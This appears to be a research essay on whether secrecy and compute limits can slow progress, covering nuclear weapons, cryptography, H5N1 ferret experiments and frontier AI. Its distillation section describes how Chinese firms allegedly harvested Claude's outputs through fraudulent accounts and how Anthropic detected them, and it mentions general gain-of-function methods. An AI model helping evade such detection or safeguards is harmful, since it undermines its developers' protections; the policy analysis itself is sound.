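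By early 1943 physicists had the essential idea of the atomic bomb, and some thought that putting one together would be easy once the uranium or plutonium arrived. The first plan for the laboratory at Los Alamos provided for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries, but within three years the technical staff numbered about 3,000. They had to learn how to purify and shape plutonium, cast explosives without cracks or bubbles, and set off every part of a shell of explosive at almost the same instant.

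In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb and a sketch with measurements. After the war, a Soviet physicist joined the office that handled such material and found about 10,000 pages of reports in its safes, according to *Notes on Dark Sun*. Soviet designers set out simply to copy the American bomb. Mackenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* points out that this still took them four years, slightly longer than the original project. Britain also took longer than the original project, although British scientists had worked at Los Alamos.

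Those four years don't show only the effect of lacking tacit knowledge, because the Soviet Union also had to build a plutonium industry in a country wrecked by war. Livermore is a cleaner test because its designers had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, yet their first two bombs failed. However, they were deliberately trying unfamiliar designs, which would have raised the risk of failure for anyone. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme slower and more expensive but is unlikely to stop it.

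Dennis also warns that such barriers weaken over time. When biologists first used the polymerase chain reaction, a way of copying DNA, each laboratory depended on a technician with "golden hands". Manufacturers later built the skill into a machine that any laboratory can buy.

Nuclear weapons therefore meet the conditions on recognition and physical inputs very well. They meet the condition on rediscovery less well, at least for the ideas. Fission research was open until 1939, and by early 1940 scientists in America, France, Germany and the Soviet Union had all worked out that a reactor might be possible. A newcomer could not get the material or the practical skill from a library.

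### Public-key cryptography, discovered twice

Cryptography is a closer parallel to machine learning because its ideas are also mathematics, and anyone with a computer can try them. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a key, for instance by courier. Public-key cryptography removes this step. With the method now named after Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two people can agree on a secret key even if an eavesdropper reads every message they exchange.

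Suppose Anna and Ben openly agree to use the numbers 5 and 23. Anna secretly picks 7, raises 5 to the power 7 and divides by 23. She announces the remainder, 17. Ben secretly picks 3, does the same and announces 10. Anna raises Ben's 10 to her secret power 7, Ben raises Anna's 17 to his secret power 3, and each divides by 23. Both get a remainder of 14, which becomes their key. An eavesdropper has heard 5, 23, 17 and 10, but needs one of the secret powers to get 14. With numbers this small, anyone can find a secret power by trial and error, but with numbers hundreds of digits long, no ordinary computer can do it in a reasonable time.

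Mathematicians at Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), Britain's signals-intelligence agency, discovered public-key encryption, which needs no shared secret key, before Diffie and Hellman did, but told nobody outside the agency. In January 1970 James Ellis showed that it was possible in principle, but his scheme was impractical. In November 1973 Clifford Cocks found a practical method, which he later recalled had taken him about half an hour. In 1974 Malcolm Williamson found another, which Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, calls remarkably similar to Diffie and Hellman's.

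Diffie and Hellman, at Stanford University, published the general idea and their method in 1976. A year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced RSA, which was essentially Cocks's method. GCHQ did not disclose its work until December 1997. Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

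GCHQ's secrecy worked as well as a government could hope, since nothing seems to have leaked. But it kept the methods from outsiders only until they discovered them independently.

| Discovery | Found in secret | Found by outsiders | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret key | Ellis, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | about 6 years |
| RSA | Cocks, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | about 3½ years |
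| Diffie–Hellman key exchange | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | about 2 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, 1974 | Biham and Shamir, about 1990 | about 16 years |

Differential cryptanalysis is the best evidence that a mathematical secret can survive for a long time. It is a way of attacking a cipher by changing a message slightly and studying how the change spreads through the encrypted text. IBM's engineers knew of it while designing the Data Encryption Standard, the cipher the American government adopted for civilian use in 1977. They kept it secret after discussing it with the National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, as one of them, Don Coppersmith, revealed in 1994. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir had by then rediscovered it in Israel.

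One likely reason for the difference is how many people outside government worked on each problem. Businesses were connecting their computers in the 1970s and needed a way to share keys, which drew outside researchers to that problem. Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, began working on it in 1974 without knowing of anyone else's efforts. Few people outside government studied how to break modern ciphers until later.

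### The NSA and the universities

The public discovery of these methods alarmed the NSA, which feared that foreign governments would adopt codes it could not break, or learn that their existing ones were weak. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes several attempts to slow the field.

In 1977 an engineering society received a letter warning that papers at its upcoming conference might break the law on arms exports. The writer, Joseph Meyer, gave only his home address but turned out to work for the NSA. The agency's director denied that it had tried to suppress the papers, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own. The conference went ahead, and some professors presented their students' papers so that the universities' lawyers would defend the speakers.

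The government had more direct power over patents. In 1978 the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, to keep his encryption device secret or face two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. It gave no reasons and did not say how long the order would last. Three inventors in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After protests in the press, the government withdrew both orders within the year.

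Research grants gave the government another way to restrict publication. In 1980 the NSA told the National Science Foundation that proposals by Adleman and Rivest could produce results too dangerous to publish, and suggested that the two men ask the NSA for money instead. The foundation funded them anyway, but required Adleman to submit potentially classifiable results before publication and wait up to 60 days for a decision. MIT negotiated milder terms for Rivest after pointing out that it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA at the same time as to other experts.

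A committee of academics and the NSA's chief lawyer then looked for a compromise. It rejected compulsory review, and in 1981 proposed that authors voluntarily send the NSA a copy of each paper when they submitted it to a journal. The agency could ask for changes, but authors and journals were free to ignore its requests. Davida, a committee member, dissented because he expected a voluntary system to lead to a compulsory one. By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers. It objected to two, and reached an agreement with the authors in both cases.

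The small number of objections could mean that the system worked, or that few papers were sensitive. A law review article, *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, called the system a failure. The NSA worried that one "blockbuster" paper might get through review. But the most important papers had already been published by 1978, before the review began, so it was too late to keep them secret.

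Secrecy also had drawbacks for the government that wanted it. American banks and companies needed strong encryption to protect themselves from fraud and foreign spies. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), an earlier review had concluded that achieving security through secrecy would discourage research and eventually weaken the country.

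### Weak software for foreigners

Export controls on encryption lasted longer. American law treated encryption as a munition, so a company needed a licence to sell it abroad. In the 1990s the government readily approved mass-market software for export only if its encryption key was short, typically 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. In 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, found such a key in three and a half hours by using about 250 computers to try possible values. The American versions of the same programs used 128-bit keys, which were far too long to find this way.

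Anybody abroad could read the mathematics and write a stronger encryption program than the export controls allowed. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free one called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which soon spread overseas. His supporters later printed its code in a book, because books were exempt from the controls, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages. In 1993 the US government introduced the Clipper chip, which offered strong encryption but let officials with legal authority obtain the keys. It abandoned the chip after companies and civil-liberties groups objected.

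The controls did affect ordinary users, because most people used whatever encryption came with their browser, and outside North America that was usually the weak version. The government moved most commercial encryption off the munitions list in 1996. In January 2000, after pressure from the software industry and a lawsuit by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, it lifted most restrictions on retail and open-source products. But in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could still trick many websites into using the old export-grade keys.

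Cryptography had none of the three features that make research easy to control. Officials had trouble telling a dangerous theorem from a harmless one, the work needed no scarce materials, and several people independently found the central ideas within a few years. Export rules still delayed the widespread use of strong encryption for most of a decade, because they constrained a few large companies that could not hide the products they sold.

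### Bird flu in ferrets

In 2011 two laboratories altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people in flu experiments. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam introduced three mutations and then passed the virus from ferret to ferret until it spread on its own. As few as five mutations seemed to be enough. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin put an H5 gene with four mutations into the milder virus that caused the 2009 flu pandemic. Both men hoped to learn which changes in wild viruses should worry health officials. Such work, which gives a pathogen a new or stronger ability, is called gain-of-function research.

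The NIH had funded both projects, and the papers had been submitted to *Science* and *Nature* before any security body examined them. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, asked the journals to print the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The board had never made such a request before. The journals were willing to comply if the government found a way to give the full papers to scientists who needed them.

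No such system existed, and building one proved too difficult. Officials would have had to decide which of the world's thousands of flu researchers could see the details, and then trust them all to keep those details secret. Fouchier had also described his main results at a conference in Malta in September 2011. In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured full publication after a delay. The American board reviewed revised versions of both papers in March and reversed itself, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by twelve votes to six for Fouchier's. *Nature* published in May and *Science* in June, so the request delayed the details by about half a year.

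The Dutch government instead used export controls, telling Fouchier that he needed a licence to send his paper to an American journal. He applied under protest and received one.

A list of mutations, like the critical mass of uranium, is easy to recognise as sensitive. The other conditions were less favourable to secrecy. Many countries have the high-containment laboratories and ferrets that the work needed. Passing a virus from animal to animal is an old technique, and two teams had reached similar results at about the same time.

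### Pausing the experiments

Control of the experiments lasted longer than control of the papers. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers agreed to a 60-day pause in work on making H5N1 more transmissible. They extended it to a year while governments wrote new rules. The researchers were a small group who knew one another, and most depended on public money.

In October 2014, after American government laboratories had mishandled anthrax and lost track of old vials of smallpox, the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. It could only ask privately funded scientists to pause such experiments. The NIH soon exempted several projects that it considered important for public health. The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services began to review such proposals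 before funding them. The department reviewed only a handful over the next few years. Critics blamed a narrow definition of which research needed review and the decision to let the NIH choose which projects to refer.

The COVID-19 pandemic revived the argument because some people suspect, without proof, that the pandemic began with research in Wuhan. In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a broader policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before that date, President Trump signed an executive order that went further. It ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries with inadequate oversight, and suspended such funding in the United States until officials had written a new policy. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science grants for up to five years.

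The order gave officials 120 days to replace the 2024 policy, but the deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement. Meanwhile, the NIH had told scientists to identify projects that might be covered and suspended dozens of them, including tuberculosis studies, which few people had in mind when the debate began. The order also asked for a plan to control research that receives no federal funding, because the main American tool, conditions on federal funding, does not cover it.

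### Where delay came from

Secrecy delayed results very little when several groups were already close to them. The delay was about two months for the route to plutonium and half a year for the ferret mutations. Secrecy lasted much longer when few outsiders were looking for the same result, as with IBM's attack on ciphers, but people keeping a secret seldom know how close others are. GCHQ, for example, could not have known in 1973 that outsiders would match its result in less than four years.

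Controls on what people could build caused the longest delays. Eighty years after Hiroshima, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, although students can learn the principles from a textbook. Secrecy, inspections, treaties, security guarantees to allies and the cost of making fissile material all contributed. Controls on encryption had a similar effect on a smaller scale, leaving most foreign customers without strong methods that any foreign programmer could read about.

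Voluntary restraint also worked surprisingly well. Physicists withheld papers in 1940, cryptographers sent theirs to the NSA, and flu researchers stopped their own experiments. All three groups were small. Wallerstein doubted that the cryptography scheme would suit other sciences, because it covered a few dozen researchers who wrote fewer than 100 papers a year, and the agency had its own experts who could understand the papers.

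## How fast do machine-learning ideas spread today?

Machine learning is a much larger field than nuclear physics was in 1940 or cryptography in 1980. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, received more than 21,000 submissions in 2025. Most authors post their papers online as preprints before a journal or conference accepts them, and many release their code. Researchers on another continent can read such a paper the same day and start testing the method.

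Many important ideas are still published, including those of several leading Chinese companies. But the American companies with the most capable models now publish little about how they make them, although sceptics about restriction tend to assume that all important ideas are published. These companies' ideas reach outsiders mainly when staff change employers, when somebody steals them or when another group works them out. Rivals can also copy what a product does without learning the idea behind it.

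### What the leading companies stopped publishing

OpenAI's 2020 paper introducing its language model GPT-3 gave the model's size (175 billion parameters), the sources of its training text and the amount of computation used to train it. OpenAI's report on GPT-4, in March 2023, was about 100 pages long but left out all of this, along with the training method. The company cited competition and safety as its reasons.

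Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built its reputation on published research, but in 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that it had tightened its rules on publishing. According to the report, as reposted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), the laboratory had placed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said that the laboratory had also held back work that showed Google's models performing poorly. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing.

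In 2026 leading companies usually release a new model with a "system card", a long document that describes the model's abilities, test results and safety measures but explains very little about how to build one. The research institute Epoch AI keeps a table of how much computation was used to train each model. It has no figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, the flagship models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released in early 2026. Anyone can calculate the figure for V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek reported that V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses 37 billion of its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, to process each token. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, which gives a total of about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the same as Epoch AI's figure.

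DeepSeek also lets anyone download V3's weights. People who download an open-weight model can see its design, though not its training data or the failed experiments that preceded it. The developer cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded.

Some companies now worry about what rivals might learn from their models. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* quotes a passage from Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable that describes safeguards on requests related to developing frontier language models. Anthropic explained that it was concerned about speeding up AI development as a whole. Its blog post about the model did not mention these safeguards.

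Papers and weights also cross borders more easily than researchers do. In 2020, *The AI Community Splinters* described complaints from researchers in developing countries that it was hard to get visas for conferences in the United States and Canada. NeurIPS added a second site in Mexico City in 2025, partly for people who had trouble getting American visas. Early that year the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese officials had advised leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, for fear they would give away secrets. These obstacles reduce the conversations in which researchers learn which variants of a method failed, though they don't stop anyone from reading a paper.

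### What departing staff take with them

Knowing which ideas failed is valuable because small experiments can mislead. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) reports people in the industry as saying that many ideas that do well in small tests do badly at full scale. Someone who has watched a large company try fifty ideas can tell a new employer which three worked, without taking any documents.

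Researchers change employers often. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Of those who left DeepMind in the previous twelve months, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. In 2023 DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and engineers for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it was hiring only two. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, one of the eight inventors of the transformer and a leader of Google's work on Gemini, moved to OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for DeepMind's protein-structure model AlphaFold, moved to Anthropic within a day of Shazeer's move.

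A contract can forbid a researcher from taking files or revealing trade secrets, but it is much harder to stop her from using her judgement about what is worth trying. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, also voids most agreements that forbid employees from joining a competitor. However, Zeki's figures count only people, and nobody has measured how many ideas moved with them.

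Restricting publication may give scientists one more reason to leave a company. Zeki's researchers suggested that DeepMind's publication rules had weakened one of its main attractions for scientists, because its hiring fell at about the same time. The timing is weak evidence, since the current and former employees who spoke to Nolan also mentioned rivals' cash offers, frustration with Google's position in the AI race and the chance to get shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public.

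Some people do steal documents. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A jury convicted the engineer, Linwei Ding, in January 2026. The files he took mostly concerned Google's chips and the software that runs its data centres, which are harder to work out from published papers than a learning algorithm is. The *New York Times* reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details of the company's technology from staff discussions. OpenAI had told its employees but not the public.

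Yusuf Mahmood warned a US House committee in April 2026 that Chinese companies and state-backed operatives were becoming more aggressive in stealing American AI. It is impossible to tell from the known cases how common such theft is, because victims cannot report spying they have not detected. The American public did not learn of Klaus Fuchs's wartime spying until 1950.

### Copying a model through its answers

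A company can hide how it made a model, but it has to show customers the model's answers. In distillation, a developer sends thousands of questions to a strong model, the teacher, and saves the answers. It then adjusts the weights of another model, the student, until the student tends to answer similarly. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. When a rival distills a company's model, the student can acquire a skill even though the rival never finds out how the teacher learned it.

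In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models on a large scale (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). It counted more than 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 150,000 by DeepSeek, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in all. That averages about 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily produce. Anthropic detected the campaigns by looking across many accounts and finding shared payment methods, synchronised timing and thousands of near-identical prompts aimed at the same skill.

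DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest of the three. It gave Claude finished answers and asked it to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to them. This produced examples of reasoning for another model to imitate. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, so that its own model could learn from the grades. MiniMax was still collecting data when Anthropic released a new model, and within 24 hours MiniMax had switched nearly half its traffic to that model.

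More accusations have followed. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and America's cybersecurity agency published a joint advisory on the practice. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the advisory listed which American models each company had targeted and how the company had disguised its requests. At the end of that month, Ruberry (2026) reported a similar charge against Moonshot in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation.

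Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and no independent body has published account records or training data that would show whether the accusations are true. But evidence of the general practice also comes from Chinese researchers themselves. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, in which researchers openly describe training on the outputs of American models. For instance, in a November 2024 paper, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and used translation to turn them into 10,750 training examples in two languages. The team also warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

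Sources disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know the Chinese developers' operations said it was one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, apparently thought distillation helped. *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company's founder forbade researchers to distil rival models and accepted slower progress as a result.

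A company can make distillation harder without withdrawing its product. In October 2026 IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reported Anthropic's early estimate that new safeguards had cut the data distillers collected from its models by 90 to 99 per cent. Anonymous sources said the Chinese companies had then turned to OpenAI, whose defences were looser. If so, one company's precautions did little to stop distillation while a rival sold access to a similarly capable model.

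### The secret of o1

The method behind OpenAI's o1 is the clearest recent example of an important method that its inventors tried to keep to themselves. OpenAI released an early version of the model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. Unlike most earlier chatbots, o1-preview wrote out a long chain of reasoning before answering, and it did far better on difficult mathematics and programming. OpenAI said that it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earns a reward, and that results improved with more training and more time spent reasoning. It didn't explain the training method, and it hid the full reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

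DeepSeek showed a preview of a similar model on 20 November. Two months later, on 20 January 2025, it released DeepSeek-R1 with open weights and a paper describing the method, which turned out to be fairly simple. The model receives a problem with a known solution and writes a group of answers. A program gives each answer a reward, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training procedure then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

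$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here *r<sub>i</sub>* is the reward for one answer, *A<sub>i</sub>* is its advantage, and mean(*r*) and std(*r*) are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about –0.6. Training makes the words in answers with a positive advantage more likely and the words in answers with a negative advantage less likely. If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem.

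DeepSeek first tried this on a model that had not been trained on worked examples of long reasoning. The model's score on a competition for American high-school students rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent, and it started to write longer chains of reasoning and check its own work. For R1, DeepSeek added some worked examples and further rounds of training.

DeepSeek had published this way of comparing answers in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview appeared. OpenAI's competitors still lacked evidence that spending heavily on such training was worthwhile, and OpenAI supplied much of it when it announced o1. They could also buy access to the product, whereas Flerov had had to guess from silence.

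American agencies dispute where R1's training data came from, so the model is not a clear case of rediscovery. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) summarises their claim that DeepSeek had run an organised distillation campaign since late 2024 to generate data for R1. DeepSeek told reviewers of the R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, that the model had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. Even if the agencies are right, the published method works without such data. Within days of R1's release, a group at Berkeley reported reproducing the basic effect in a small model on a number puzzle, for less than $30 of computing.

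Other groups were working on similar methods. Moonshot published its own account of training a reasoning model by reinforcement learning the same week DeepSeek did. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, had described a related method of rewarding checkable answers in November 2024.

The secret therefore lasted about four months after OpenAI's product appeared, but OpenAI probably had the idea before the release. In November 2023 Reuters reported on an internal OpenAI project called Q*, which could solve some school-level mathematics problems, and Reuters later linked Q* to the work on reasoning. If that project led to o1, OpenAI was ahead for at least fourteen months. Nobody outside the company knows how much of the final method existed in 2023, or even whether o1 used the same method as R1.

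### Independent rediscovery

Machine-learning researchers have long discovered the same methods independently. In December 2013 Diederik Kingma and Max Welling, in Amsterdam, posted a paper on what became known as the variational autoencoder, a way of training a network to generate new images or other data. Danilo Rezende and two colleagues at DeepMind in London posted essentially the same method about four weeks later, so withholding the first paper would have delayed the method's publication by less than a month.

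We cannot learn from examples like this how often rediscovery happens or how long it usually takes, because we notice a secret only after somebody else has found it. An algorithm that a company has used alone for five years would not be among the examples.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Nobody can observe a company's secret methods directly, so researchers measure how long other developers take to match the performance of its models. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI did this in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026), using an index that combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models). For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier.

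The lag depends on how "significantly" is defined. The scores are uncertain, so Edwards and Emberson recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. They counted an open model as level with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. When they instead required a higher best-estimate score, the lag rose to six months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it was released in April 2026. That beat the 150.0 of GPT-5, from August 2025, but not the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, so on the stricter test it was at least five months behind.

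In July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares models' ability to attack computer systems on 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. On the short tasks, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On the networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a long attack by itself, it matched a closed model from nearly seven months earlier. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025. It warned that its results don't show how far open-weight models lag in other skills.

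| Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI's index, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| Epoch AI's test of furniture assembly from photographs, 2026 | about 7 months |
| AISI's short cyber tasks, 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI's simulated networks, 2026 | nearly 7 months |

DeepSeek's own estimate is similar. As Lawfare reports, the company wrote that its V4 model trailed the best by about three to six months.

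The true gap may be wider. Edwards and Emberson point out that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. *How far behind are open models* compared the two kinds of test and concluded that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. On that estimate, Epoch AI's four-month gap would be seven or eight months. The leading companies also don't always release their best models, so a public release can come well after a discovery.

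### Why the lag is only indirect evidence

A developer can know a method and still be unable to use it. Some of the lag of DeepSeek's V4 model came from a shortage of hardware and money rather than ideas. DeepSeek tried to train V4 on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, failed, and had to go back to chips from the American company Nvidia, which delayed the model significantly. A Chinese technology blogger said V4 handles only text because DeepSeek had limited computing power and cash.

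*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, found that it took more than a year for an open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3 405B, to match GPT-4. The first capable open reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, arrived only four months after o1-preview. Meta had to pay for an enormous training run to match GPT-4, while DeepSeek already had a strong model in V3 and needed mainly to add a new kind of training.

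R1 also shows that a method can spread faster than the performance it makes possible. OpenAI released the full version of o1 in December 2024, and DeepSeek's method was public by January 2025. But on Epoch AI's index, R1 came within a point of o1 only after an update in May. Measuring only performance would therefore make DeepSeek look nearly six months behind on a method it had already published.

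Distillation distorts the measurement in the opposite direction, because a student model can match its teacher even if its developer knows nothing about how the teacher was trained. Moonshot's Kimi K3 may be an example. It did well on general tests, but AISI and its American counterpart found it far weaker at turning software flaws into working attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports an average score of 32 per cent, against 76 per cent for the leading American models. Those models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, and K3 in none. According to the article, K3 was weaker because it learned largely from Claude's answers, and Claude blocks advanced hacking requests, which left few such answers to copy.

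That would explain the pattern, but it isn't proven. Writing a working attack is very hard, and a model that is somewhat weaker overall might fall furthest behind on the hardest tasks anyway. If the explanation is right, K3's good general scores partly reflect copied answers, and Moonshot knows less about its rivals' methods than those scores suggest.

### Who gains time from secrecy

Secrecy gives the leading American companies very little lead over one another. Between 5 February and 8 April 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta each released a model that scored between 155 and 157 on Epoch AI's index, a difference too small for the index to detect reliably. None of the four had published its full method. They hire from one another, study one another's products and can all afford to test many ideas, so a new method probably gives the company that develops it a lead of weeks or a few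 months.

Secrecy seems to delay a well-funded company outside this group by four to eight months, counting from the release of a product. A government could not rely on this kind of secrecy for a two-year lead over its rivals. But the delay may help people who defend against misuse. AISI treats the cyber gap as time for defenders to find and repair weaknesses with the best closed models, before anyone can download an equally capable model without safeguards.

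Small groups depend most on what others publish. A university laboratory cannot run hundreds of large experiments to find out which ideas work, and it has few former OpenAI employees to ask. If all the companies that can afford those experiments kept their results secret, the laboratory might wait years for a method those companies already had. A single company can end that wait by publishing the method, as DeepSeek did for the Berkeley group.

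These estimates all come from companies selling access to the models they wanted to protect. A company that used a new method only internally would give outsiders no model outputs to copy and no proof that the method worked. It could still lose the secret through a departing employee, a spy or an independent discovery. IBM's attack on ciphers stayed secret under similar conditions, but few outsiders were looking for it. In contrast, Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier AI research.

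## Can research be slowed by limiting the computers it needs?

Secrecy delays a well-funded outsider by only a few months, so some advocates of restriction would rather control the chips that researchers need to test their ideas. Somebody has to manufacture and ship those chips and supply them with power and cooling, which makes them the closest equivalent in this field to a clinic or reactor that regulators can inspect.

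### Few factories and few large data centres

The H100, a processor that Nvidia introduced in 2022, is a convenient unit for AI hardware. It can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations (FLOP) per second. Nvidia designs the chip and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures it, using lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds. Barnett (2026) adds in *The Closing Window* that a handful of suppliers make the fast memory these chips need, and that new ways of manufacturing chips have taken decades to mature. Most of the world's AI computing capacity is in relatively few large data centres. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, so a government that knew where the chips were would have a good idea of who could train one.

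In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) treat computing hardware as the main point at which governments could intervene. One plan they describe is to stop producing new AI chips altogether, which they think might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without limits on research. Rival states could easily check compliance because chip factories are large and expensive.

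A researcher testing an idea may need far fewer chips than a company training a frontier model, and students, hospitals and film studios use the same kinds of chip. Whether limiting hardware would slow research depends on how much computing it takes to find a better algorithm.

### What 36 innovations needed

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, was the first to try to measure how much computing power algorithmic innovations require. He chose Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two open-weight models whose developers had described their training in detail, and three earlier models that these two built on. In the developers' papers he found 36 innovations in pre-training, the main phase of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text.

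For each innovation, Barnett estimated how many operations it took to train every model in the paper that introduced it. This included comparison models trained with one component removed to see whether that component matters. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips, where the paper gave it.

The transformer paper's experiments took about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose that an H100 achieves 40 per cent of its top speed. One chip could then repeat all the experiments in

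$$\frac{4\times10^{19}}{0.4\times10^{15}}=100{,}000\text{ seconds}$$

or about 28 hours. The same calculation gives very different times for other innovations in the catalogue.

| Innovation | Purpose | Year | FLOP | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | splits rare words into pieces | 2015 | 9 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 6 hours |
| Transformer | replaces word-by-word processing with attention | 2017 | 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 28 hours |
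| FlashAttention | computes attention faster | 2022 | 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 18 days |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | balance model size against amount of data | 2022 | 1 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 8 years |
| Multi-token prediction | trains a model to guess several tokens ahead | 2024 | 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 30 years |

Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations. Most of these are ways to do the same arithmetic more efficiently on many chips at once, so their inventors could test them without training a whole model. But the tests needed a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, a method for dividing a model's memory among chips, took the equivalent of 50 H100s, for example.

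### What a cap would have blocked

Barnett considered two kinds of compute cap. A FLOP cap limits the operations a person or organisation may perform in a given period, for example 10<sup>21</sup> a month. A hardware cap limits the chips they may own. Eight H100s, which fit in a single server, can perform about 8 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations in a month at 40 per cent of top speed, so a hardware cap of eight H100s would allow about eight times as many operations as that FLOP cap.

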